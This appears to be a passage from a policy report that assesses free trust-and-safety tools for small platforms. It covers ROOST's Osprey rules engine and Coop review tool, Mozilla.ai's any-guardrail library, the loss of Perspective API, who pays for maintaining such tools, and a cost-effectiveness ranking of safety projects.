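Tech.eu's *New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit* (2025) reports that ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners were Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations.

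ROOST's free tools include Coop, the review software described earlier, and Osprey, which Discord built for its own chat platform and then donated. Osprey is a *rules engine*, which applies a safety team's rules to a stream of events, such as logins, new accounts and posts. At the social network Bluesky, one rule of about 20 lines is designed to stop accounts that advertise T-shirts. If an account is new, comes from a country listed as high-risk and links to a known spam website, Osprey labels it a spammer.

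A rules engine can catch behaviour that a classifier reading one message at a time misses. The tenants' company could write a rule that suspends any account whose messages the classifier flags ten times in an hour, but a few lines of ordinary code could do the same. Osprey is built for far larger services. Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that it can process more than 5,900 events a second at Bluesky. At that rate, it could handle the chatbot's 10,100 monthly messages in about two seconds.

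ROOST helps people use models that others have released through its Model Community, but doesn't train classifiers itself. The community began with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST lists a web page for comparing the cost and performance of open safety models, help turning a written policy into instructions for a model, and regular sessions where developers can ask questions. These would probably be more useful than Osprey to the tenants' company, whose main difficulty is choosing a classifier and setting it up.

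### Who has adopted Osprey

ROOST names three users of Osprey on its website. Their sizes come from Chang and from Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*.

| User | Size | Dedicated safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Nearly 100 million people a day | Yes |
| Bluesky | About 39 million users in September 2025 | Yes |
| Matrix.org, a nonprofit chat network | Not given | Yes |

ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* quotes a senior manager for safety or safety policy at each of the three organisations, so none is a small deployer in the sense used here. Discord also had Osprey before giving it away. Smaller organisations may use Osprey without telling anyone, since they don't need permission to download it.

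ROOST acknowledges that its tools have been hard for small teams to use. In its May 2026 plan, it wrote that users had to submit changes to Osprey's rules as code, and it promised a no-code editor. It also described Coop as complicated to install and said a new version should make it accessible to smaller teams and individuals. ROOST had chosen Osprey's next features after watching safety analysts at Discord and Bluesky work. That is a sensible way to design software, but it favours organisations that employ safety analysts.

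A month after the launch, Khan (2025) predicted this difficulty in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, warning that small developers and nonprofits might lack the expertise to adapt the tools and suggesting training, grants or technical support. The question sessions are a modest start on technical support. Khan also noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were not among ROOST's backers, which would make it harder to set common standards. The article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which discloses that it has received grants from the Knight Foundation, one of ROOST's funders.

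### What the adoption figures measure

Bluesky's experience is the most detailed evidence that a ROOST tool has helped anyone. Chang reports these results in a case study published by ROOST:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 45 million events a day | How much traffic Osprey can handle |
| More than 100,000 enforcement actions a day | How often a rule leads to an action, right or wrong |
| 22 new rules a month, up from 13 | How fast the safety team works |
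| About $70,000 a year less for data storage | Money saved |

Osprey clearly works at this scale, and Bluesky's staff like it. They can now write rules themselves instead of asking a programmer. But none of the figures measures how much harm reached users before and after the change. Bluesky's membership more than doubled in the year before September 2025, so its enforcement actions would probably have risen with any tool. The case study also gives no error rate. If 5 percent of the actions were mistakes, 5,000 a day would affect innocent users.

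Bluesky's safety team cut its storage costs by $70,000, or about 70 percent, which implies that it had been spending about $100,000 a year. A five-person company doesn't have a storage bill of that size.

Discord makes the much larger claim that more than 360 million users are part of an ecosystem in which open safety tools work on their behalf. The claim's writer chairs ROOST's board. The figure includes everyone on the platforms concerned, whether or not the tools ever protected them, and presumably includes Discord's own users, whom Osprey already protected before the donation.

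Public interest in the code is an even weaker sign of use, because someone may copy software to study it and never run it. In mid-2026, 437 people had bookmarked Osprey on GitHub and 47 had copied it, according to ROOST. For Coop, the numbers were 56 and 31. ROOST also lists independent projects based on its tools, including a simplified version of Osprey that needs fewer other programs. Some of these could suit small deployers better than the originals, but ROOST warns that they may not be ready for real use.

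ROOST could run a fair test by offering free installation to 100 small platforms, helping a random half immediately and the rest six months later, and counting how many harmful posts users see in the meantime. It is better placed than most to do this because it has $27 million and a public list of interested developers.

### Making guardrails easier to swap

The closure of Perspective would matter less if deployers could switch classifiers easily. Mozilla.ai's free library any-guardrail is meant to make this possible. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that each guardrail normally needs its own code to prepare the text, run the model and interpret the result. The library contains this code for many guardrails, so a developer can try another one by changing the guardrail's name in the program and supplying any settings it needs.

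The library can save programming time, but developers still have to do the testing. In the earlier cost example, connecting a classifier took 40 hours, or $3,000 at $75 an hour. Suppose half of that time went to programming and half to choosing thresholds and testing. If the library cuts the programming to two hours, a later switch takes 22 hours and costs $1,650.

The savings may be larger for a developer who hasn't yet chosen a guardrail, because the same program can send 500 of the application's own messages to several guardrails and compare the results. The developer then doesn't have to rely on public test sets, which often conflict.

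Mozilla.ai admits that a guardrail's categories may not match the application, however easy it is to install. Most open guardrails also come from research projects in which speed was a low priority. Mozilla.ai plans to work on both problems, and it has already added some commercial guardrails to the open ones it started with. It hasn't published a measurement of how much time the library saves or whether its users choose better guardrails.

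### Who pays for upkeep

At Amazon's list price of $0.15 per 1,000 short texts, a year of traffic at Perspective's peak rate would cost about $27 million, roughly what ROOST raised for its first four years. Google probably spent much less to run Perspective, but the figure gives an idea of what users will have to replace.

What they keep when a supporter leaves depends on how the supporter gave the tool away.

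| Tool | Who made it | What happens if its maker stops supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Jigsaw | The service stops for everyone |
| Osprey | Discord, now with ROOST and volunteers | Anyone can continue to run and change the code |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Anyone with a copy of the weights can continue to run it |
| any-guardrail | Mozilla.ai | Copies keep working until a guardrail they connect to changes |

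Open code protects users from a sudden closure, but someone still has to fix its flaws. Khan cites log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs and maintained by a few developers, which turned out to have a serious flaw. A large company can assign a programmer to fix such a problem, while a small deployer usually has to wait for someone else to do it.

ROOST depends heavily on volunteers and its partners' staff. As of May 2026, 15 months after announcing its funding, it was recruiting full-time engineers for its development team but had not yet hired any. The $27 million is meant to last until early 2029, which works out to a little under $7 million a year.

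Discord has a reason to maintain Osprey because it now runs the shared version on its own platform. Jigsaw had no such stake in Perspective, which mainly served other people's websites. Discord also argues that better protection for small platforms stops threats from growing there and spreading to large ones. This resembles Varian's weakest-link case, in which a large company gains by helping a small one. But Discord has less reason to maintain features that only small deployers need.

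Businesses can also fund the upkeep of free software by selling related services. According to Discord, the company Musubi offers to run Coop for its customers. This would suit a small deployer that can afford the service but lacks the skill to run Coop itself, though it would then be paying for a nominally free tool.

Dependence on donors also creates a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI helped found ROOST, and the first model ROOST distributed was OpenAI's. ROOST runs the page where developers compare that model with its competitors. The comparison may be fair, but a small deployer without its own test results has to trust it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a tool used to evaluate AI systems be independent of the companies that make them, with enough separate funders that losing one would only slow the work. ROOST comes closer to meeting the funding condition than the independence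 condition.

They also describe a better way to end support. In 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for testing language models, to MLCommons, a nonprofit that maintains shared benchmarks. They ask Jigsaw to do something similar by publishing Perspective's models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data, or by passing the project to a group that can maintain it. If Jigsaw had done this when it announced the closure, a small forum could have kept its classifier and thresholds, but it would have had to run the model itself.

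### The case for a shared list of tools

Small deployers also need to know which free tools exist and which are about to disappear. The resource hub that Gekker and colleagues ranked first for cost-effectiveness would help. Each entry would briefly note what the tool is good and bad for, when it was last reviewed and, if necessary, that it is out of date. A small "Start here" section would serve developers who aren't security experts. One person or a small team could start the hub.

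The experts did not consider the hub especially important. Gekker and colleagues began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5 at a workshop. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and two researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. The score was:

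cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The table compares the hub with the project the experts considered most important, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. The last column is calculated from the other two.

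| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing projects + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | About 4 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | About 260 |

The hub won because it looked easy and because few people seemed to be working on it. Its importance score was the lowest of the 20 that Gekker and colleagues list in full, and most of that score may come from one participant. If 12 of the 14 participants rated the hub, a single rating of 5 would account for 8.3 of its 8.75 points.

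The count of existing projects matters just as much. If the researchers found no existing hub but missed one, the hub's correct score would be about 1.15, and it would fall to third, behind methods for auditing AI companies (1.74) and standards for red teaming (1.27). Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only public projects and that the scores are sensitive to individual judgements because the groups of experts were small.

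The low estimate of effort is probably right for a hub's first version, since listing 50 tools might take a few weeks. Keeping the list accurate takes longer. If a curator spent two hours retesting each tool every three months, 50 tools would take 400 hours a year, or $30,000 at $75 an hour. If nobody paid for this work, the hub could still list Perspective in January.
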